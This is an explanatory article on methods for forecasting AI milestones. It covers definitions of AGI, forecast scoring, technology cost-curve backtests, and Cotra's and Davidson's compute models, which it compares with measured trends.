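# Whether technical tools for forecasting AI milestones exist

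## What AI milestone forecasts predict and how a forecasting tool is tested

AI milestone forecasting means estimating when AI will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. The milestone can be as narrow as a score on a mathematics test or as broad as machines that can do every job people do. Some forecasters model how much computation advanced AI will need, and some extend trends in test results. Others survey AI researchers or run tournaments in which people post probabilities and receive a score once the outcome is known. Officials, investors and AI companies use these forecasts to plan.

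There is no agreement on whether these tools work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, a public policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and called its forecasting infrastructure immature. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, concedes much of this. It warns that data support only some of the parameter values in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The group still builds models. Anyone who plans for the future already has a view of it, and a model lets other people read and change the assumptions behind that view.

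The group's best guess is also that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. The same post includes a counterexample from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, who says his earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up well although he wrote it almost entirely from intuition.

The two positions are compatible, because an explicit model can be better than an unstated guess and still not be good enough to plan around. Judging whether it is good enough requires knowing clearly what it forecasts and having a way to check it.

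### The basic terms

A *milestone* is a stated level of AI ability or effect whose arrival someone forecasts. A *timeline* is the forecast, usually a probability distribution over dates. People tend to quote only its median, which the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines as the time at which there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The median doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster in the group, put his median for full automation of an AI company's coding work at mid-2032. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085, which means he gave a 10% chance that the milestone would not arrive until after 2085.

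*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, but forecasters define it very differently. A predicted date for AGI therefore means little without the forecaster's definition. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has said that AGI is already here, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* adds that he meant an AI agent able to create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires every human cognitive ability, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics as Einstein did, as well as physical skill. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

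Surveys of AI researchers use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) with a fixed definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Transformative AI* is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

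A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and *training compute* is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. One that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, contributes 10^22 FLOP to training compute. Ten thousand such chips contribute 10^26 FLOP.

Developers also find better training methods, so reaching the same level of performance takes less compute each year. This is *algorithmic progress*. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as last year, with methods that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, such as FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems.

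### Three different targets

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasts often treat as one. A capability exists once any AI system has it, even if that system is used only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and workflows. Economic change comes last, when productivity, wages or employment visibly shift.

They give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Suppose a company builds AGI in 2029, legal and practical obstacles keep most firms from using it until the late 2030s, and employment figures first change in 2046. Both forecasters would be right, but averaging their dates would give 2037 or 2038, which predicts neither the arrival of AGI nor its effect on labour.

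The length of time between the three events is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues point to the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, because software needs no new wiring. A long gap is therefore possible, but the factory precedent is weak evidence of how long it would be.

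Forecasts of AI capabilities can differ sharply from forecasts of AI's economic effects, even when the same people make both. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030. The same median respondents expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. Their modest growth forecasts therefore did not reflect scepticism about the technology.

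A survey from the AI company Anthropic found more disagreement about the capabilities themselves. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Yet in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups disagree far more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs. However, Anthropic surveyed its own employees, and unemployment is a different outcome from growth.

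Even people who study these milestones can mix them up. Besides HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so this milestone, like HLMI, is about capability. The combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2116, against 2047 for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues incorrectly say that it also requires economic deployment. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, which is one of several explanations that Grace and colleagues consider for the 69-year gap.

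### Calculation, trend and judgment

Forecasters get from present evidence to a future date in three main ways.

A model can compute the date from measured inputs. In the simplest case the modeller estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires (R), how much developers have now (C), and the factor by which that amount grows each year (g). The wait in years is then

log(R / C) / log(g).

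If a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the milestone is three years away. Serious models let the growth rate change over time and run the calculation thousands of times with different inputs, which produces a distribution of dates.

Trend extrapolation extends the curve of some quantity over time to estimate when it will cross a chosen line, without modelling its causes. The AI Futures Project does this with the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, revenue would grow 5,000-fold in about six years, reaching $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, at the end of 2031. The group gives this result some weight but finds something silly in the exercise, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled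 off. It is also unclear how much revenue would count as AGI.

Surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms combine many people's judgments of a milestone's probability or date. The combined figure does not show whether respondents did any calculations, and it can change considerably with the wording of the question.

Published forecasts often mix a model's output with the forecaster's judgment. When Lifland ran the AI Futures Model with his own parameter values, the median for automated coding was late 2030. He then moved it to mid-2032 by hand, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The group calls the adjusted figure an "all-things-considered" forecast. If it proves accurate, that will be partly due to Lifland's judgment, so the model's own output needs to be scored separately.

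### Six tests for a forecasting tool

The field has no agreed standard for when a forecasting method is good enough to rely on. The following six tests serve as the yardstick from here on:

1. The target has a definition precise enough for people who disagree about AI to agree on whether it has happened.
2. The inputs are measurements and not guesses.
3. Someone has tested the link from the inputs to the target.
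4. Past forecasts have scores, and those scores show how large the error is at each distance ahead.
5. The answer stays roughly the same when reasonable assumptions change.
6. Other people have reproduced the result.

A tool can pass some of these tests and fail others, but failing the first makes the other five almost irrelevant. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, on a Korean blog, that the prediction doesn't define AGI, although Benaich is otherwise careful about scoring. He marked his ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has already come true by Huang's definition of AGI, but AGI will almost certainly take longer by Hassabis's.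 In January 2026 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, and a few months later he said "2030 plus or minus a year", as Marcus (2026) noted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, prefers the later estimate.

The second and third tests give different results surprisingly often. The AI Futures Model starts from measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. To get a date from these measurements, its builders have to decide what task length would correspond to an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. They describe that step as a guess, and better measurements would not make it less of one.

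The formula above illustrates the fifth test. Overestimating the requirement by a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast date three years too late if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about five years too late if it grows fourfold. A modeller who knows the requirement only to within a factor of a million therefore has a range of dates six to ten years wide, even with no other uncertainty.

Changes in a model's structure can matter just as much. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median forecast for full coding automation moved later by three to five years, and the group says the improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. Readers of the earlier model therefore could not have known how much its forecast depended on the way it was built rather than on evidence about AI.

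The sixth test is reproduction, which requires someone else to rebuild the model or reach the same answer by another method. Openness alone is not enough. The AI Futures Project runs a website where anyone can change the parameters and see how the forecast date changes. This reveals the model's assumptions, but it may not reveal a mistake in the equations.

### Scoring a forecast

The fourth test needs a way to score probabilities, usually the *Brier score*. This is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.49. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

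Because the error is squared, forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for one who exaggerates to 90% and 0.30 for one who claims certainty.

*Calibration* is a separate property. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Good calibration alone is not very useful. If ten of twenty milestones arrive on time, a forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives 90% to ten of the milestones, of which nine arrive on time, and 10% to the other ten, of which one does. This forecaster also has perfect calibration but gets a better score, 0.09, because the forecasts separate the milestones that are likely to arrive on time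 from those that are not.

Both measures need many *resolved forecasts*, meaning forecasts with known outcomes, and these are hard to get for AI timelines. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. The forecast's squared error will be 0.01 if HLMI has not arrived by the end of that year and 0.81 if it has. Neither result would show much about the quality of the forecast, since events given a well-judged 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. AGI will also arrive at most once, so a track record has to come from smaller, nearer milestones, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to larger, more distant ones.

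Some forecasts of those nearer milestones can now be tested. The writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and estimated that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved 94% by September 2026. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He scored the forecasts himself, but the numbers are specific enough for others to check.

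He attributes the misses to often setting his forecasts halfway between the old pace of AI progress and a recent, faster one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the speed-up would last. An error like that affects every question at once, so five forecasts that share one assumption are closer to a single test of it than to five separate tests.

A *backtest* is a faster way to test a forecasting tool than waiting for its forecasts to come due. The forecaster picks a past year, uses only the data available then to forecast the following years, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this from many starting years shows how the error grows as forecasts reach further ahead. The main danger is hindsight, because whoever designs the method already knows which trends continued and may unintentionally choose a method that would have predicted them.

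A short data history also limits backtests. With yearly data from 2010 to 2025 and forecasts made from 2015 onward, a backtest yields ten forecasts one year ahead but only one forecast ten years ahead. Many AI data series are even shorter, and the milestones people most want to date may be a decade or more away.

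## Technology cost curves, a method whose errors have been measured

A forecaster who lacks one long data history can sometimes pool many short ones. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They used a simple rule to make thousands of forecasts from hundreds of past starting points, then measured how far off the forecasts were at each distance into the future. None of the technologies they studied is an AI system, but their work shows what a forecast with a known error looks like and how much data it takes to make one.

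### The data and the rule

Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Thirty-nine of these are chemicals or metals, such as styrene and aluminium. The rest include transistors, hard drives, solar panels, cars, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. Many of the histories cover only 15 or 20 years, though American milk's covers 79. Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar panels, 40% for transistors and more than half for DNA sequencing.

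The forecasting rule assumes that a technology's cost keeps changing at its recent average rate, with random shocks along the way:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, called the *drift*, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this model a *random walk with drift*. The same equation is used for every technology, but each has its own μ and K.

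A forecast requires only two numbers, the latest cost and the cost m years earlier. If a product's price fell from $100 to $60 over the past five years, the rule projects another 40% fall in each of the next two five-year periods, to $36 and then $21.60.

Forecasters more commonly fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost. That treats every shock as temporary, so a price that jumps above the line should soon return to it. In a random walk the jump is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts. The random walk also implies that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, because the shocks add up.

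### How the error grows

The error in a forecast t years ahead has two parts. One is the sum of the shocks in those t years, which has a variance of K²t. The other comes from the drift, which the forecaster has to estimate from m noisy years. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it over t years multiplies the variance by t². Adding the two parts gives

variance of the error = K² (t + t²/m).

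With m = 5, the expression in brackets is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 10 + 100/5 = 30 for one ten years ahead. The variance is therefore 25 times as large at ten years, and the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is five times as large.

The table gives the typical error in units of K for a short and a long data history.

| Years ahead | Fitted on 5 years | Fitted on 33 years |
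|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 5.48 | 3.61 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 5.67 |

For solar panels, K is about 0.15. With five years of data, the typical forecast error is therefore about 18% one year ahead and a factor of 2.3 ten years ahead.

When a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back (t greater than m), uncertainty about the drift adds more to the error than future shocks do. Measuring monthly instead of yearly barely helps, because the precision of the drift estimate in a random walk depends on the length of the record rather than the number of data points. The forecaster also has to estimate K, the size of the shocks. Estimating K doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated noise when m = 5, and makes it infinite when m = 3.

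### The backtest

For each technology, Farmer and Lafond started from every possible past year, fitted the rule to the previous five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 reached no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated noise, which put milk and transistors on the same scale and let them pool the errors.

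The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula assumes that shocks are independent, but in the data an unusually good year for costs tended to precede another good one. This *autocorrelation* makes the total error grow faster, because shocks in the same direction add up. Farmer and Lafond corrected for it by letting each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well at almost every distance.

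Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it produced that match, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance. Averaging the values estimated from individual technologies gives only 0.25, which their tests reject. Still, one adjustable number had to fit errors at 20 different forecast distances, and it could easily have failed. The forecasts also overlap, so they provide far less independent evidence than the same number of separate forecasts would. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated datasets with the same overlaps and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

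A more serious problem is that the researchers selected the 53 technologies using the complete records, which excluded nuclear power because its cost rose. Someone forecasting in the 1960s could not have known that solar panels would get much cheaper and nuclear power would not, so forecasts made at the time would probably have had larger errors than the backtest shows. There is also some sign that the rule slightly overestimates progress beyond about 11 years.

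Experts have their own biases, and for decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using expert opinion alongside their method, which has the advantage that users know roughly how large its errors tend to be.

### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar panels, excluding installation, from 33 years of price changes up to 2013. Panels cost $0.82 per watt that year. Their parameters imply a median of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% interval from about $0.02 to $1.20. They gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

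The same method can estimate when a cost will cross a threshold. Suppose a rival technology cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and does not get cheaper on average. Solar, whose cost falls 10% a year, catches up after about 11 years, in 2024, and the error formula gives the probability that it catches up by any other year. The date is very uncertain, even though solar is well measured and has three decades of data. The typical error in the forecast 2024 solar price is a factor of about 2.2, or roughly eight years of progress at the trend rate.

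*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a review for the International Renewable Energy Agency, put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at $44 per megawatt-hour. That was the same as the year before and 89% below 2010, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, a trade-press report on the review. The fall since 2010 averages about 14% a year. This is encouraging for the forecast but does not measure its accuracy, because the cost of electricity also includes installation and financing, and the period begins three years before the forecast does.

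Dardour and colleagues expect declines to continue to 2035, but more slowly because the technology has matured. The random walk does not model maturity. It extends the past average, so its forecast slows only as slower years enter the data. A plateau would still fall within the wide interval for 2030, but the central forecast would be too optimistic.

### Moore's law as a forecast and a target

The rule generalises Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The prediction held for decades, and Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computing improved even faster than exponentially over longer periods. Their data for transistors are also unusually smooth. Yearly changes typically differed from the average yearly change by about half its size, compared with one and a half times its size for solar modules.

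Moore's law may have held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a target, which encouraged the investment needed to meet it. Companies planned new generations of chips around the expected pace and drew up shared roadmaps, so the makers of equipment and materials knew what they would need to have ready and when. A company that fell behind risked losing customers to its rivals.

Moore's law is imperfect evidence that technology is predictable, because its past accuracy partly reflects the money and effort that companies spent on keeping to its schedule. If they can no longer afford to do so, it would be a poor guide to what happens next. But a target is unlikely to explain the steady fall in the cost of styrene or vinyl chloride, so self-fulfilling predictions probably do not account for the wider pattern of falling costs. The falling price of computation, which compute models of AI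 timelines use as an input, is the part of AI forecasting that most resembles the technologies in the backtest.

### Later tests

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*, extended the method to *experience curves*, in which cost depends on cumulative production rather than the date. They tested it on 51 products and technologies and found it worked reasonably well. If production grows exponentially, forecasts based on cumulative production are almost the same as those based on the date.

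The group has also tested forecasts of adoption, using data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*). Adoption typically follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. In backtests, their central forecasts were usually within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead and when adoption had reached only 5%. They suggest AI as one application, but such a forecast would cover how widely people use AI, not when it gains a given capability.

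Individual forecasts can still be very uncertain. Wagenvoort and colleagues' 90% interval for solar generation in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) warns against treating S-curves as universal laws, because careless use can make a noisy and politically contested process look inevitable. Farmer and Lafond also co-authored both later tests, so these extend their own work and are only weak evidence of independent reproduction.

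The closest AI equivalents track the price of a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how fast the cost of running a benchmark has fallen for models of equal ability. Its regression treats errors as independent, an assumption Farmer and Lafond argue against for forecasting. The assumption may be adequate for estimating the past decline, but it would understate how far future prices could drift from the trend.

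*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure the quality-adjusted price per completed task. It had only 16 months of data and could not establish whether the price was rising or falling. Two-thirds of the observations also relied on measurements made after the months they described. A fair backtest cannot use these observations, because a forecaster at the time would not have had them.

### What AI milestones lack

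Farmer and Lafond had decades of cost data on many technologies, and the meaning of cost stayed fairly stable over that time. Even so, their measurements were imperfect, since a television today is a much better product than one from the 1950s. AI benchmarks are harder to compare over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach *saturation* within two years of release, which means the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A longer trend then has to combine results from different tests, and a jump in the data may come from the new test rather than the models.

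*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) shows how this can make a forecast fail. It began as an attempt to build a model that would predict the dates of AI capability milestones from past events, and became an audit of the evidence when that attempt failed. It concludes that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target has a workable definition, the observations are comparable, and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the measuring instrument.

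Treating each benchmark as a separate technology and pooling the forecast errors could help with short histories, as pooling did for chemicals and hardware. But the same few companies build the models that score highest on most benchmarks, using similar methods and the same supply of chips. A slowdown in investment would affect all the trends at once, so 50 benchmarks would provide much less independent evidence than 50 technologies with mostly separate causes of progress.

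Rapid progress would not necessarily make the dates more precise either. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, and its typical yearly shock was about as large as its average yearly change. The records of AI trends are too short to determine whether they follow this pattern.

Cost also changes continuously, so a forecast of it can be tested every year, whereas AGI is a threshold that would be crossed once. The solar example shows that a threshold can be forecast when it is a known point on a measured scale, such as a rival's price. Nobody has established what benchmark score or price per task would amount to AGI. A well-tested trend could give a range for either figure five years from now, but someone would still have to decide where the threshold lies before that range could be turned into a date for AGI.

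## Compute models of AI timelines

Compute models estimate how much computation it would take to train some very capable AI, then use measured trends to estimate when a developer could afford it. The required computation is far harder to estimate than the trends, since nobody has trained such a system.

Most later models build on Biological Anchors (Bio Anchors), which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, which had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors*. Her milestone is transformative AI in the form of a single trained model running in many copies. She forecast when someone could afford to train that model, which may differ from when someone actually trains it.

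### Six estimates from biology

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" one. She used six possible answers as anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the central value and weight of each anchor in its summary.

The *evolution anchor* counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. The total is about 10^41 FLOP.

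The *lifetime anchor* counts only the computation one human brain performs between birth and age 32. Cotra raised the raw estimate from about 10^27 FLOP to 10^28, because human designs are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and because the lower figure would have implied that then-existing models had a good chance of being transformative. Even after the increase, the two anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion.

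Three *neural network anchors* carry most of the weight. They ask what it would take to train an artificial network that uses about as much computation per second of thought as the brain does:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds of training.

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words. The amount of training depends on how many examples the model needs and how long each one lasts. Cotra estimated the number of examples partly from scaling laws. The length of each is the *horizon length*, roughly how much work the model must do before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon is seconds for a true-or-false question about a sentence and might be years for a business strategy.

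Nobody can measure the horizon that transformative AI would need, and Cotra called it her largest source of uncertainty. She divided the possibilities into three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

Finally, the *genome anchor* assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes. It uses a long horizon because evolution provides very sparse feedback on whether a genome works.

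Based on her own judgment, Cotra gave these anchors a combined weight of 90% and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of them are much too low.

### When the compute becomes affordable

The other half of the model consists of three trends, which Cotra ran from 2025 to 2100:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.
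- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling about a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

As yearly multiples these are about 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3. Their product is the growth in effective compute, about 2.5x a year.

Cotra expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, when a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had become four times as efficient since 2020, the run would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor requires about 19 million times as much, which would take a little under 19 years to reach at a growth rate of 2.5x a year. The last column of the table shows the result of this simplified calculation for each anchor.

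| Anchor | Central requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2037 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2040 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2050 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2060 |

The calculation ignores Cotra's limits, which push the later dates back. Without them, the largest run would cost over $600 billion by 2044, more than 1% of even the largest national economy today. Her full model also treats each anchor as a wide range of values. It puts the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Later accounts that give 2053 or "the 2050s" describe the same forecast.

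### Adding the effect of automated research

Bio Anchors leaves out how AI might help AI research before it becomes transformative. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model around that help and summarised the model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He uses "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from doing some of the economy's cognitive work to doing all of it.

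Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, "readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. He weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020, so "20% automation" covers tasks that accounted for a fifth of that pay. This definition is more precise than most, but Davidson concedes that most such quantities have no straightforward measure.

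Davidson's model uses two numbers to link effective compute to automation. The first is the compute required for AGI, which he put at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, drawing mainly on Cotra's anchors. The second is the *effective FLOP gap*, the ratio of the compute needed for 100% automation to the compute needed for 20%. His best guess was 10,000, which puts 20% automation at 10^32 FLOP. The model interpolates between the two points.

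The simulation then runs as a loop. A larger training run produces AI that can do more tasks, including some in algorithm and chip design. Human researchers move to the tasks that remain. If AI takes over 20% of research tasks, people have 25% more time for each of the others. Davidson conservatively estimates that this speeds up research by about 1.3x, rising to 1.8x at 40% automation. Faster research raises the effective compute of the next training run, which automates more tasks. Investment also jumps once AI's economic potential becomes obvious. In the simulations, automation shortens the climb from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson gave even odds that the climb would take less than three years, assuming AGI arrives this century.

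If the requirement for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap between it and the requirement for useful AI brings AGI sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and has longer to speed up research. Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, which Davidson estimates corresponds to only about ten times as much training compute. Language models, however, seemed likely to need about 10,000 times as much compute for some benchmarks as for others. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside assessment of the report, argues that several of these figures are lower bounds, so Davidson should have leaned towards the largest instead of averaging them. The reviewer thought the gap could exceed a factor of 100 million if some jobs require the kind of training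 used for game-playing systems, which needs more compute.

The model's code adds an assumption by deriving the requirement for low levels of automation from the size of the gap. As a result, evidence that the hardest tasks need more compute makes the easy ones easier to automate, which it should not do. For example, if the hardest tasks turned out to need 1,000 times more compute than expected, with no change for the task at the 20% mark, the code would make 5% automation about 12 times easier to reach and start the rush of investment roughly 2.5 years earlier.

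Users can also get very different dates out of the model, as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project showed in a comment under Davidson's post. He lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, cut the gap to 100 and doubled the return on software research. In the model, explosive growth then began in mid-2028, about when he already expected it, whereas Davidson's settings led to full automation around 2040. Both could defend their inputs, and no data available in 2023 could settle which were right.

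Davidson also acknowledged in the same discussion that his model assumes investment will surge after a certain point, without accounting for whether AI companies would earn enough to justify it. Epoch AI was already working on a model that would account for this. That model, GATE (2025), combines a compute model of AI progress with a model of economic growth in which investment depends on expected returns. It extends Davidson's approach to wages, output and investment, but it still needs an estimate of how much compute full automation requires.

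### Comparing the inputs with the data

By 2025, Epoch AI had measured several trends that Cotra and Davidson had to guess. John Crox put those measurements into Davidson's model, and Alexander used the results to evaluate Cotra's report as well in his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

Crox gives about 2040 as Davidson's original forecast for full automation, while Alexander gives 2043. The dates probably differ because the model has two outputs. One is a single run with Davidson's best-guess inputs. The other summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, as Epoch AI describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

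The size of the input error is less certain. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, when it got 10.7 times better. But 3.6x is also his figure for the measured growth in *physical* compute, which he multiplies by 3.0x for algorithms to reach 10.7x, so the forecast figure may be a mistake. Cotra's rates multiply to about 2.5x a year after 2025, and Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's model. Crox puts measured growth at about 12x, because he puts growth in physical compute at four to five times a year.

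The choice of growth rate matters because the waiting time is inversely proportional to its logarithm. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP is 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher. If training compute grows 3.6x a year, it reaches that level in 12 / log10(3.6) = 12 / 0.556, or about 22 years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, from 2020 |
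|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x (Alexander's figure for the forecasts) | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.6x (Cotra's rates with measured algorithmic progress) | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7x (Alexander's measured figure) | 12 | 2032 |

Only the first row comes close to Cotra's published median, which is another reason to prefer 2.5x. The match is rough because a constant rate leaves out both the rapid growth she expected before 2025, which would make the date earlier, and her later limits on spending and prices, which would delay it.

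Alexander says both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation. They left out the increasing length of training runs, but he thinks their big mistake was algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when the measured rate was 200%. The third row supports his view, since correcting that estimate alone removes 14 of the 18 years between the first row and the last.

His credit for the other inputs needs qualifying. Cotra expected compute for the largest run to grow about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2025, which was close to the actual rate. After that, she expected changes in spending and prices together to multiply compute by only 1.9 a year. Davidson's inputs imply much the same rate for physical compute from 2022, but the measured rate was at least 3.6x. Davidson therefore underestimated hardware growth almost as badly as algorithmic progress. Cotra's slower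 rate can't be scored yet because it applies to the years after 2025.

### What moved the date to 2030

Alexander reports that Davidson's model estimates AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. This account leaves out a step, because Crox made two changes and only the first uses measured growth.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | about 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
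| Lower requirement for full automation | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Average of Crox's scenarios | 2030 |

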